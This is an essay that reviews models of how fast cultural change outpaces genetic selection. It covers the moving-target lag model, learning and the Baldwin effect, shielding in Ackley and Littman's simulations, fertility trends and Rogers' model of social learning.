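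A shift in a score predicts a smaller shift in the trait. If the correlation between them is 0.3, a change of 0.05 standard deviations in the score predicts a change of only 0.015 standard deviations in the trait. The scores miss some genetic influences, so better scores might reveal faster change. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui think it is too early to say whether selection is having an important effect on the population's average traits.

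Selection was strongest among people with low incomes and little education, and for many scores its direction depended on how old women were when they first gave birth. When selection makes the same gene variants more common in one group and less common in another, the population as a whole changes less.

There is evidence from Iceland that genes have responded to selection. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (Meitern and Hõrak, 2025) describes a study by Augustine Kong and colleagues of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Gene variants associated with more education became measurably less common within a few generations. Yet education has expanded throughout the developed world while selection favoured women with less of it. Such a genetic change can go unnoticed because social change in the opposite direction is so much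 larger.

### Selection and behaviour in Estonia

Meitern and Hõrak's study lets us compare the two speeds on a single trait, women's age at first birth. They used the national population register to study Estonians born between 1925 and 1977. Mothers who started earlier had more children. Starting one standard deviation later went with a reduction in children equal to 30% of the average for their birth year among women with only primary education, and 14% among women with higher education.

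If genes influence the age at which women have their first child, selection should gradually lower that age. The speed depends on heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from inherited differences. Suppose, for illustration, that heritability is 0.2 and the standard deviation of age at first birth is five years. Selection among highly educated women would then lower the average age by 0.14 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.14 years, or about 50 days, in a generation.

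The average age at first birth among these women rose from 24.4 for those born in 1966 to 27.4 for those born in 1977. This three-year rise took less than half a generation and went in the opposite direction to selection. Even if heritability were 1, its maximum, selection would have lowered the age by only 0.7 years in a full generation.

For most of the period, though, behaviour had moved in the direction selection favoured. Among Estonian women as a whole, age at first birth fell until the cohort born in 1965, then began to rise. Meitern and Hõrak attribute the early start partly to Soviet housing policy. The state controlled most housing, and having a child improved a young couple's chances of getting an apartment. That incentive disappeared after the Soviet system collapsed. Social change was far faster than genetic change during both the fall and the rise, so its speed does not explain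 the reversal.

The Estonian figures are limited as evidence about genes because they record which women had more children, and some of the differences in timing have nothing to do with inheritance. They also leave out women who had no children, which probably makes selection for an early start look weaker than it is. But Meitern and Hõrak cite a longer record, from pre-industrial Finland, which also suggests that behaviour can persist despite selection. Age at first birth there stayed fairly high for 350 years, even though selection strongly favoured starting earlier.

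### When culture solves the problem first

Fast cultural change can do more than outrun selection. It can also remove the need for a genetic response, which Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, an early version of their 2025 paper, call cultural preemption. They explain culture's greater speed with a version of the breeder's equation, a standard formula for the response to selection:

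Δ*Z* = *h*²*S* / *G*

Δ*Z* is the change in a trait per unit of time, and *h*² is the trait's heritability. *S* measures how far the people who pass the trait on differ from the average, and *G* is the time between acquiring the trait and passing it on. *G* is a human generation for genes but can be much shorter for culture.

If *h*² and *S* are the same for culture and genes, the ratio of their speeds depends only on their values of *G*. A skill that people pass on after a year would change 25 times faster than a genetic trait with a generation of 25 years, and a rumour that people pass on after a day would change about 9,000 times faster, which is another reason no single number can describe the speed of culture. Waring and Wood argue that *h*² and *S* can also be higher for culture, because teachers correct mistakes and learners choose whom to copy. They concede that cultural heritability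 varies a lot, and that learning from many people at once tends to lower *S*. The equation shows how fast culture could change, but they do not apply it to measured values for any particular custom.

The evidence offered for preemption consists of examples in which people found a remedy long before selection could have changed their bodies. Caesarean sections save women whose labour would once have killed them, which weakens selection against the traits that make birth dangerous. Daughters born this way are more likely to need the operation themselves. People who cannot digest milk can take lactase pills, and surgeons remove wisdom teeth that no longer fit.

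A fast inner loop can create genetic selection as well as prevent it. Waring and Wood describe how the cultural practice of dairying led to the spread of gene variants that let adults digest milk. They chose their examples to illustrate each pattern, so the examples cannot show how often preemption happens or whether it is becoming more common. Their 2021 literature review concluded that culture increasingly bypasses genetic evolution, but it also synthesized other people's work and did not measure a trend.

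Their proposal goes much further than this evidence. They think humans are partway through a transition from genetic to cultural inheritance, and that cultural groups will eventually replace individuals as the main units of evolution. To track the transition, they suggest an index that divides the variation in human traits that culture explains by the variation that culture and genes explain together. If culture explained 30% of the variation in some trait and genes 20%, the index would be 0.6. It would be close to 1 if the transition were complete.

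Waring and Wood estimate that humans have recently entered the stage where preemption dominates, but they have not tracked the index over time. They acknowledge that genes still play an "overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits. The University of Maine describes the idea as a testable theory and says the mathematical models and a long-term data collection project are still to come.

Even if they are right about preemption, people will not necessarily have fewer descendants. A woman who survives a difficult birth can have more children, and surrogacy and fertility treatment give children to people who could not otherwise have had any. In these cases culture outpaced genetic selection and raised the fitness of the people who used it.

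## How far a slow loop falls behind a fast one

Culture changes dozens of times faster than genes, but we can't work out the resulting loss of fitness from that fact alone. Biologists who study climate change have a similar problem, because warming alters the conditions that animals and plants are adapted to. They use a model to calculate the loss of fitness from the rate of change. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the many versions of this model, the simplest of which needs only a few lines of algebra.

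### A target that keeps moving

The model follows one trait, such as the date on which birds lay their eggs. At any time, one value of the trait, the optimum, gives the highest fitness, and fitness falls on either side of it in a bell-shaped curve. The environment moves the optimum by *k* each generation. The population's average follows, because individuals nearer the optimum leave more offspring and their offspring resemble them. The lag, *L*, is the distance between the average and the optimum.

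In each generation selection closes a fraction *s* of this distance:

*s* = genetic variance / (genetic variance + *V*ₛ)

Genetic variance is the part of the variation between individuals that they pass on to their offspring. *V*ₛ measures how weak selection is. A large *V*ₛ means a broad bell curve, so an individual some way from the fittest value loses little fitness. Marshall, Burgess and Connallon (2016) derive the same response from the shape of the curve in *Global change, life‐history complexity and the potential for evolutionary rescue*. They divide by the width of the curve plus all the variation in the trait, so *V*ₛ here has to include the variation that offspring do not inherit.

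The lag in the next generation is whatever selection left of the old lag, plus the new movement:

next lag = (1 − *s*)*L* + *k*

If the population starts out well adapted, the lag grows at first, because selection is weak near the top of the curve. But selection removes *sL* each generation, which increases as the lag does, and eventually it removes exactly as much as the environment adds. The lag then stays the same from one generation to the next:

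*L* = (1 − *s*)*L* + *k*, so *L* = *k*/*s*

From then on the population evolves just as fast as the environment changes, but it never catches up. The gap depends on the speed of the target divided by the responsiveness of the genes.

A population's average fitness, as a share of what it would be without any lag, is

exp(−*L*² / 2(genetic variance + *V*ₛ))

Since *L* is proportional to *k*, the exponent grows with *k* squared. Doubling the speed of change therefore roughly quadruples the loss, as long as the loss is small.

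*Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* (Bertram and Shafiei, 2026) takes 20 as the standard value of *V*ₛ and 5 for strong selection, in units that set the non-inherited variance to 1. Suppose the genetic variance is 0.4, which gives a heritability of 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, well within the usual range. Then *s* is 0.4/20.4, or about 0.02. If the fittest value moves by 0.01 each generation, the lag settles at 0.5 and reduces fitness by 0.6%. If it moves ten times faster, by 0.1 each generation, the lag settles at 5.1 and reduces fitness by 47%, a loss more than seventy times larger.

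Weak selection makes this worse. With stronger selection (a *V*ₛ of 5) and the same movement of 0.1, the lag is only 1.35 and the loss 16%. When the fitness curve is broad, selection has little effect until the population is far from the peak, and by then everyone's fitness is low. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope". Very strong selection also lowers fitness, because it penalises even the ordinary variation around the average.

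The steady lag also takes a long time to develop. With an *s* of 0.02, the lag takes 35 generations to reach half its final size, or nearly 900 years for a species with 25-year generations. Industrial societies have existed for perhaps eight generations. If the fittest value moved by 0.1 each generation, it would have moved 0.8 and the lag would be 0.75. Over so few generations, the lag is nearly the whole distance moved, and it makes little difference whether genes respond slowly or very slowly. But this lag would reduce fitness by only 1.4%. The fittest value would have to move by about 0.7 each generation for the population to lose nearly half its fitness in eight generations.

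### The limit on sustained genetic change

A population that loses enough fitness starts to shrink. Suppose individuals would leave 1.5 surviving offspring each if there were no lag. The 47% loss in the example above reduces this to 0.79, and the population shrinks towards extinction. It can only just maintain its numbers if the fittest value moves by about 0.08 a generation, which is 0.07 standard deviations of the trait.

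The usual limit of about 0.1 standard deviations per generation comes from calculations like this one. Kopp and Matuszewski consider it a roughly correct rule of thumb. Large populations with high heritability and strong selection can evolve faster, and any population can evolve faster for a while if many of its members die. During one drought, the average beak size of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85% of the birds died.

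The calculation holds the genetic variance constant, but a moving target tends to increase it because rare gene variants become useful and spread. Kopp and Matuszewski report that in large populations this can raise the variance up to fourfold. In the worked example, a rise from 0.4 to 1.6 would cut the lag from 5.1 to 1.35 and the loss from 47% to 4%. Bertram and Shafiei found large increases in variance in simulations where the fittest value wandered at random instead of moving steadily in one direction. So *s* is not a fixed property of a species, and the simple model probably exaggerates the lag of a large population over the long run. But the extra variance takes many generations to build up, so it helps little against rapid change.

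A constant *k* is also unrealistic, especially for changes that people have caused. Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, modelled environments whose rate of change rises or falls over time. At the same average rate, accelerating and slowing change both carried a higher risk of extinction than steady change, unless the species had plenty of genetic variation or could adjust without genetic change.

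Studies of wild animals provide some evidence of such lags. Radchuk, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient*, collected 71 studies, nearly all of birds, with records of a trait, the climate and the strength of selection over many years. As springs grew warmer, events such as egg-laying happened earlier. Individuals that were earlier than the rest still did better, and their advantage showed no trend over the years. The advantage would have shrunk if the birds had been catching up, and grown if they had been falling further behind. The model predicts this pattern once a lag has become constant.

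Radchuk and colleagues then estimated whether these lags were large enough to make the populations shrink. Assuming a broad fitness curve, the lags were large enough in 9 of 13 species. But the original studies had not measured the breadth of the curve, so the team borrowed values from other species. Most of the birds are also common species, such as the great tit. The steady lag is much better supported than the forecast of decline.

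For the argument about humans, the lag matters more than the limit. A population can lag by a steady amount for a very long time without shrinking, but its members will have lower fitness than they would without the lag.

### What learning makes good

Many birds lay earlier in a warm spring than in a cold one without any change in their genes. Compensation, *b*, is the share of an environmental change that learning or some other flexible response makes good in this way. If the fittest value moves by *k* and behaviour follows it by *bk* straight away, only *k*(1 − *b*) is left for selection to deal with:

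*L* = *k*(1 − *b*)/*s*

The effect on the worked example is large.

| Movement per generation (*k*) | Compensation (*b*) | Steady lag | Fitness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 5.1 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 7.7 | 76% |

With a compensation of 0.9, a population that learns does as well in a fast-changing environment as a population that doesn't learn would do in one changing a tenth as fast. If compensation is negative, learning moves behaviour away from the fittest value, and the lag is larger than it would be if nobody learned.

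This formula simplifies a model from *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010), which uses two slopes that biologists can measure: how far the trait shifts in response to a given change in the environment, and how far the fittest value shifts. If each degree of warming makes the best laying date five days earlier, and the birds respond by laying four days earlier, compensation is 4/5, or 0.8. Chevin and colleagues add that flexibility may itself reduce fitness, because an animal has to build and run the machinery for it. If the reduction is large enough, a moderate amount of flexibility serves a population better than a large amount.

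Compensation also slows genetic change because it weakens selection on genes. In the population with a *b* of 0.9, the fittest value moves by 10 units over 100 generations. Learning supplies 9 of them, genes supply a little under 0.6, and the remaining lag is about 0.4. These animals are well adapted as long as they can learn, but their genes are about 9.4 units behind the fittest value. Caesarean sections, one of Waring and Wood's examples of preemption, have a similar effect.

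More learning helps only up to a *b* of 1, where the lag disappears. Beyond that, behaviour overshoots, and at a *b* of 2 the population is as far from the fittest value as it would be without learning, but on the opposite side. Negative values of *b* also occur in nature. In some of the studies that Radchuk and colleagues collected, selection favoured earlier breeding but the animals bred later. They also cite Columbian ground squirrels, which have been coming out of hibernation later and have had lower fitness as a result.

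Culture can carry behaviour away from the fittest value even when the environment, and so the fittest value, stays the same. If it does so by *k* each generation, the distance grows exactly as before and settles at *k*/*s*, because the model depends only on the distance and not on whether behaviour or the fittest value is moving.

A high speed ratio is therefore compatible with almost any lag. A faster learner can cover more distance in a generation, so *b* can be further from zero, but the sign of *b* depends on what the learner is trying to get. If two populations had the same genes and changed their behaviour equally quickly, one could end up with a tenth of the lag it would have had without learning, and the other with several times as much.

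### When learning speeds up selection and when it slows it down

So far *s* has been independent of learning. But learning changes which individuals do well, and so it can change how quickly genes respond.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that learning can speed up genetic evolution. They simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains, each controlled by one gene. A brain was useful only if all 20 connections were right, which was one arrangement out of more than a million. An organism with 19 connections right had no advantage over one with none right, so selection could not favor partial progress. Without learning, the simulated population never found the right arrangement.

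Hinton and Nowlan then added a third form of each gene, which left its connection open. During its life, an organism tried random settings for its open connections and stopped if it found the right combination. *The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) describes the scoring. Each organism had up to 1,000 tries. It scored 20 if it was born with the right combination, 1 if it never found it, and something in between if it found it during its life, with a higher score for finding it earlier.

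An organism with ten genes right and ten connections open has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess. It has about a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime, and its expected score is 7.9. An organism with 15 genes right and five connections open needs only 32 guesses on average, and its expected score is 19.4. With learning, having more of the right genes raises the expected score, although no organism passes on what it has learned. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection could then gradually replace the open connections with correct inherited ones. This is the Baldwin effect, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed something like it in 1896.

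In the same simulation, learning also weakens selection. Going from five open connections to one raises the expected score only from 19.4 to just under 20, because a few guesses are enough to set the last connections correctly. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that there was very little selection to fix the last few genes. Biologists call it the hiding effect when learning lets individuals with worse genes catch up like this. *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, by Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, traces the name to a 1997 paper by Giles Mayley.

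Hinton and Nowlan chose a problem that was nearly impossible without learning. They thought the Baldwin effect would be of little interest where fitness already rises smoothly towards the best genes, as it does in the moving-target model.

Twenty years later, *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection* (Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki, 2007) gave a general condition for which effect occurs. When selection favours a trait in one direction, a little more learning speeds up genetic change if it makes the slope relating genes to the logarithm of fitness steeper in that direction, and slows genetic change if it makes the slope flatter.

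The logarithm is there because selection depends on fitness ratios. Suppose two genetic types have fitnesses of 1 and 2 without learning, so the better type leaves twice as many offspring. If learning adds 1 to each, the fitnesses become 2 and 3, the ratio falls to 1.5, and selection weakens. If learning doubles both, the ratio is still 2 and selection is unchanged. If it doubles the worse type's fitness and triples the better one's, the fitnesses become 2 and 6, and selection strengthens. So learning speeds up genetic change when individuals with better genes gain proportionally more from it.

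In the moving-target model, positive compensation always produces the hiding effect. The curve of log fitness gets flatter towards the top, so moving everyone the same distance towards the fittest value puts them all on a gentler slope. Harmful learning moves everyone away from the fittest value. This increases the lag, but it also puts them on a steeper slope, which strengthens the opposing selection and speeds up the genetic response.

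Both effects have appeared in real animals. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on either pineapple or orange and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on one of them. They first gave some populations a chance to learn which fruit to avoid by making it taste bitter for a few hours. After 23 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured which fruit the flies preferred without training.

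When the experimenters bred from the eggs on pineapple, the preference for pineapple rose from 42% to 48% in flies that could not learn and to 55% in flies that could. When they bred from the eggs on orange, the preference for orange rose from 58% to 72% without learning but only to 66% with it. Learning therefore sped up genetic change toward pineapple and slowed it toward orange. Paenke and colleagues suggest that flies with middling preferences gain most from learning, because a fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, and a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little to learn. Selection for pineapple started below the middle, where a stronger inherited preference makes learning more useful. Selection for orange started above it, where a stronger preference makes learning less useful. A simulation based on this idea reproduced the pattern, but they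 chose its settings knowing the results, and Mery and Kawecki discuss other explanations.

The hiding effect is weaker when learning puts the learner at a disadvantage. Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, points out that a learner uses energy and performs badly until it has learned, and that some mistakes are fatal. Even when every member of a population can learn a useful behaviour, those who need less learning have an advantage, so the behaviour may slowly become inborn. *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* also uses such disadvantages to explain a Baldwin effect in simulated agents that learn to move. Mayley assumes that learning and selection reward the same thing. If learners pursue something else, selection would not favour making the learned behaviour inborn and may well work against it.

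### Will fertility recover?

If modern culture has led people to have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, selection should favour people who are less affected by it. Whether this will raise birth rates depends on whether the cultural change was a single event or is still going on.

If the fittest value jumps once and then stays constant, the population catches up. After the jump, *k* is zero, so the lag shrinks by a fraction *s* every generation. With an *s* of 0.02, half the lag is gone after 35 generations.

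Fertility could respond much faster than that. Where nearly all children survive, as in the Uppsala cohort, the number of children a person has is nearly the same as fitness, so selection on it is strong. Suppose that half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of the children then come from the larger families, and the average child comes from a family of 2.5 children. If children inherit a fifth of the difference, and nothing else changes, the next generation will have 2.1 children each. At that rate, fertility would rise from 1.7 to the replacement level of 2.1 in about a century.

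In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*, Collins and Page (2019) use this mechanism to forecast world population. The United Nations' projections assumed that once a country had completed the transition to small families, its fertility would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead modeled people as partly inheriting their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children. In their model, children from large families make up a growing share of each generation, so fertility rises and the world's population becomes larger than the United Nations projected.

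*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) treats the same resemblance between parents and children as cultural. In its model, people adopt lifestyles partly from their parents and partly from others, and these lifestyles lead to larger or smaller families. If no new lifestyles appear, those that favour large families spread and fertility recovers, much as it does for Collins and Page. But if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing quickly enough, fertility can stay low indefinitely.

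The two forecasts correspond to the two versions of the model. Collins and Page describe a population catching up after a single shift, and Kolk and colleagues add the possibility of a target that keeps moving. The arithmetic is much the same whether children take after their parents because of genes or upbringing, since large families contribute more children either way.

Kolk and colleagues' version is more likely to hold for at least the next few generations, because culture can change fertility faster than selection can. World fertility has fallen by more than one child per generation since the 1960s. A further cultural decline at less than a tenth of that pace would cancel an inherited gain of 0.1 children per generation. Selection for larger families may well be under way already, but birth rates could still keep falling. If culture instead shifted towards larger families, fertility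 would recover long before genes had contributed much.

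## What lifetime learning and culture are aimed at

In the moving-target model, learning makes the lag smaller if compensation is positive and larger if it is negative. The model does not explain the sign of compensation, which depends on what leads a learner to repeat one action and drop another, or to copy one person's habit and ignore someone else's.

In software, a learner's speed and direction can be separate terms in a single line of code. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, give some of their simulated creatures a learning rule of this form:

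change in settings = α × (+1 or −1) × (the change that makes the last action more likely)

The middle term is +1 if the creature's situation has just improved by its own standard, and −1 if it has got worse. Doubling the learning rate, α, doubles every change, whatever the standard is. Reversing the standard makes the creature learn to do the opposite at the same rate.

### Where the standard comes from

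Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that part of an animal's standard for what counts as good has to be inborn. Learning such a standard requires an earlier one to guide the learning, so the first can't have been learned.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, simulated agents whose standard for judging situations could evolve. As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the simulation in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, agents moved around a grid that contained food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two small neural networks. The evaluation network scored the agent's current situation, using weights that stayed fixed for life. The action network chose where to move, and its weights changed as the agent learned. Each agent inherited its evaluation weights and the starting values of its action weights.

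At each time step:

1. The evaluation network scored the agent's current situation.
2. The program compared this score with the one from the step before.
3. If the score had risen, the action network's weights changed to make the last move more likely in similar situations. If it had fallen, they changed to make that move less likely.
4. The updated action network chose the next move, to one of the four neighbouring squares.

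Suppose an agent inherits high scores for being near food. If it steps north and ends up beside a plant, its score rises, and it becomes more likely to step north the next time there is a plant in that direction. An agent that inherited high scores for being near predators would learn in the same way to approach them.

Selection in Ackley and Littman's simulation came entirely from births and deaths, not from scores they gave the agents. An agent died if it ran out of energy or a predator killed it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy. Its offspring inherited a mutated copy of its genome or a mixture of its genome and a neighbour's.

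Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before they died out. On average, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. According to the lecture notes *GAs in Scientific Models*, this is because it is easier to specify how to judge well than how to act well. A network may only need to give high scores for being near food to judge well, but to act well it needs the right move for every direction in which the food might be.

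The original paper reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times. Populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps with learning and evolution, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. This order matches the original, but agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than those with evolution alone. The results are good evidence that learning helps quickly, but they are poor evidence about the long-run effects of evolution because each run stopped at 2,000 steps, which gives selection little time to improve anything.

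### What happened to the inherited judgements

In their longer runs, Ackley and Littman also tracked which genes varied between agents. Selection removes harmful mutations, which keeps the genes they occur in much the same across the population, while mutations that make no difference accumulate.

In early generations, the genes that made agents value food hardly varied, while the genes for their moves at birth varied a lot. Agents had to learn to approach food, and only those that valued being near food could learn to do so. Later, agents approached food from birth. The genes for doing so hardly varied, while the genes for valuing food had begun to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or determined its strength.

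The same thing happened with predators, except that there the judgements became wrong. Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues, in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, quote Ackley and Littman's explanation that agents born able to evade carnivores no longer needed to learn how. Because these agents behaved well anyway, selection did not remove their bad judgements, an effect Ackley and Littman called shielding. An agent that flees before a predator comes near probably has little chance to learn from its mistaken liking for predators.

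Shielding means that selection keeps an inner objective in line with fitness only while behaviour depends on that objective. A population can look well adapted even though its inherited judgements have deteriorated, and nothing goes wrong until its members need to learn again. If a new predator appeared that their inborn behaviour did not cover, these agents might learn to approach it, and a higher learning rate would only make them do so sooner.

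If the judgements are still sound, fast learning can deal with changes that selection cannot follow. Damoulas and colleagues simulated agents that had to meet internal needs, such as energy. Some agents inherited only a reward function, which scored changes in their internal state, and learned which actions produced those changes. Others inherited a value for each action and did not learn. When the researchers reversed the actions' effects every generation, so that an action that had raised energy now lowered it, the learners still reached perfect scores and the others did not. Even when the reversals came only once in 600 generations, the non-learners' fitness dropped suddenly each time.

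The learners did well because meeting their needs was always good for their fitness. If a full store of energy had also been harmful, they would have filled it just as quickly and been worse off.

Learning can also act directly on reproduction. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) describe an evolving system in which agents must choose to mate to have offspring, and learning can strengthen or weaken their preference for any action. They note that agents might therefore unlearn mating, so that learning would counteract evolution. This could happen if, for example, the reward depended on energy and mating used energy.

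An inner objective does not have to match fitness exactly. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, agents could sense their own health and energy, which made judging easy. Batali and Grundy's simulated worlds had 16 possible states, and agents had no direct indication of which were better for fitness. In some of these worlds, the agents evolved fairly accurate judgements with systematic distortions, and the distortions often led to better behaviour. A distorted judgement can steer a learner towards a good strategy, much as an exaggerated fear of heights might keep a child from climbing onto a roof.

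### Whom people learn from

Culture has no single evaluation network, and what spreads depends partly on who passes it on. If children learn a habit only from their parents, the habit spreads when its carriers have more children than other people and disappears when they have fewer. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of constant size have a habit that halves the size of their families. If all their children copy them and nobody else does, there will be 500 carriers after one generation and about 31 after five.

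A habit that also passes between peers can make up for these losses by recruitment. Shuler (2020), in *A theoretical treatment of memetic traits using gene-meme, meme-meme and population equilibrium*, gives a simple formula for this:

carriers in the next generation = carriers now × (1 − *F*) × (1 + *R*)

The habit reduces its carriers' reproduction by a fraction *F*, and each carrier recruits *R* new people per generation. The habit spreads if (1 − *F*)(1 + *R*) > 1, which means *R* > *F*/(1 − *F*).

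For the habit that halves family size, *F* is 0.5, so each carrier must recruit more than one other person for the habit to spread. If each recruits 1.5, the number of carriers is multiplied by 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 each generation. The original 1,000 become about 3,050 in five generations, even though carriers have half as many children as everyone else. The formula assumes there are plenty of people left to recruit. Growth slows as the habit becomes common and fewer remain.

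Shuler shortens the condition to *R* > *F* by dropping the product of the two terms. This is accurate enough when *F* is small but fails when *F* is as large as it is here. When *R* is 0.6, the shortened condition predicts that the habit will spread, but the full formula gives 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, so the number of carriers falls by 20% each generation.

Teachers, employers and celebrities are another route. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed how a habit can gain through such people what it loses through parents. In a simple version, a share *a* of what children learn comes from teachers and the rest from their parents. People with the habit have half as many children as average but are *t* times as likely to become teachers. While the habit is rare, its frequency multiplies each generation by

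0.5(1 − *a*) + *at*

If half of what children learn comes from teachers, the habit spreads when its carriers are more than 1.5 times as likely as average to become teachers. If only a fifth comes from teachers, carriers must be more than three times as likely. People who have children late or not at all have more time for study and promotion, so a habit of having small families could plausibly exceed the lower threshold.

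The speed of culture affects these conditions through *R*. If recruitment increases the number of carriers by 3% a year, it roughly doubles that number over a 25-year generation, giving an *R* of about 1.1. That is just enough to sustain a habit that halves family size. A population whose members only learned from their parents as children could never reach that *R*. But faster recruitment raises *R* for every habit, including those that lead to larger families. As *R* increases, *F* has less influence on what spreads, and a habit's success depends mostly on how attractive it is.

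Fast transmission between peers therefore lets habits spread regardless of their effect on fertility, but it does not favor habits that reduce it. This can still lower fitness, because if people already behave in nearly the best way for their fitness, most changes will reduce it. But a large and lasting decline in family size requires many changes in the same direction, and speed alone does not explain why the habits that caught on so often reduced fertility.

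### The leash

The opposing view is that genes limit how far culture can diverge from fitness, because they build the brains that copy it. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) describes the usual argument. If culture tended to reduce fitness, people with a weaker capacity for it would have had more descendants, and selection would have altered or destroyed that capacity. Since people still have it, the argument goes, culture must generally improve fitness.

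The best-known form of this idea is the "leash" of Charles Lumsden and Edward O. Wilson, which tightens as selection changes the genes that bias what people learn. In their 1981 book *Genes, Mind, and Culture*, they also estimated that genes and culture can change each other substantially in as few as 50 generations, or about a thousand years (the "thousand-year rule").

The rule is plausible if selection is strong. Suppose 1% of people carry a gene that protects them from a harmful habit, and they leave 10% more descendants than others. After 50 generations, about 54% of the population carries the gene. If their advantage is only 1%, 1.6% of the population carries it.

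Even under the favourable assumptions, genetic selection would take a thousand years, which is too slow to prevent a modern divergence. After eight generations, roughly the age of industrial society, the gene with a 10% advantage would have risen from 1% to only 2.1%. Selection also works better against some habits than others. A gene that makes people want children whatever the fashion keeps its advantage, while one that protects against a particular habit loses its advantage as soon as people take up a different habit.

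Shuler argues the other extreme, that a harmful habit that reaches everyone could drive a population extinct without selection being able to stop it. This assumes that everyone is equally susceptible. If some people's genes incline them to resist the habit, or to have more children despite it, selection can favor those genes, but it may still be too slow to prevent extinction.

Selection may also have prepared people by influencing what they copy and from whom. For example, a child might learn more readily that snakes are dangerous than that flowers are, and people might prefer to copy the best hunter in the camp. Because these biases exist before a new habit appears, they can affect whether people adopt it before genes have time to respond. But the biases are adaptations to the past, like the taste for sugar. Copying successful people helps fitness if successful people have more surviving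 children. In societies where high-status families are small, as in the pattern Daniel Vining described, the same bias can lead others to have small families too.

Shuler suggests a more cautious defence of distrusting a new custom until its followers have visibly done well. He concedes that this would not stop habits whose harm is delayed. Low fertility is a good example, because its full effect on someone's number of descendants takes generations to appear, and the family may look prosperous in the meantime.

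### Culture that spreads without raising fitness

More basically, culture need not improve fitness just because selection produced it. Rogers built a model in which selection favours social learning, yet the population ends up no fitter than it would have been without it.

In the model, the environment has two possible states, each with one right behaviour. Individual learners always find out which behaviour is right, but learning lowers their fitness. Copiers adopt the behaviour of a random member of the previous generation. Copying lowers fitness less, but the copied behaviour may be out of date. In each generation, the environment is disturbed with probability *u*, after which the two states are equally likely.

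For example, suppose that fitness is 3 for the right behaviour and 1 for the wrong one, that finding out costs 0.5, and that copying is free. An individual learner's fitness is then always 2.5. If a share *p* of the population are copiers, a copier's average fitness is

2 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*))

With a *u* of 0.2, this gives the following results.

| Share who copy | Individual learner's fitness | Copier's fitness | Population average |
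|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 2.29 | 2.31 |

The first copiers do very well, because nearly everyone they could copy has recently checked the environment. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers, and their information gets older. The advantage disappears when 75% of the population copies, and selection keeps the share there. The average is then 2.5, the same as before anyone copied. The average is higher when only half the population copies, but copying keeps spreading past that point because each additional copier still gains.

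Without copying, everyone behaves appropriately, but at the equilibrium only about 81% do. Average fitness is the same in both cases because copiers avoid the fitness penalty of learning for themselves. If that penalty were 0.95 instead of 0.5, only 53% would behave appropriately, barely better than guessing. Rogers concludes that selection always constrains culture to some extent in his model, but that the constraint on behaviour can be very weak.

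Rogers assumes that culture settles down effectively instantly compared with genes, so the speed ratio is practically unlimited. Yet average fitness at equilibrium is no lower than it would be without culture, and no individual could gain by switching between copying and learning. This result depends on what the inner loop is aimed at. Individual learners in the model always discover what is best for their fitness, and copiers get an out-of-date version of the same information. The model doesn't let anyone become a teacher by having fewer children.

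Rogers did not think his model described human culture, which most people agree has been enormously useful. He noted that people, unlike the learners in his model, may copy those who are doing well, favour useful behaviours, improve on what they copy, or copy only when they lack good information of their own. He also assumed that a behaviour's value does not depend on how many others adopt it, which is more reasonable for finding food than for social behaviour.

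Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, propose that learners copy first and work the problem out alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose everyone in the example above does this and notices mistakes immediately. Everyone in the previous generation ended up with the right behaviour, so copying it is right 90% of the time. Only the remaining 10% have to learn alone, which lowers their fitness by 0.5, so average fitness is 3 − 0.05 = 2.95, well above 2.5. Culture now raises fitness because copying usually spares people that loss, and they correct copied behaviour that has gone out of date.

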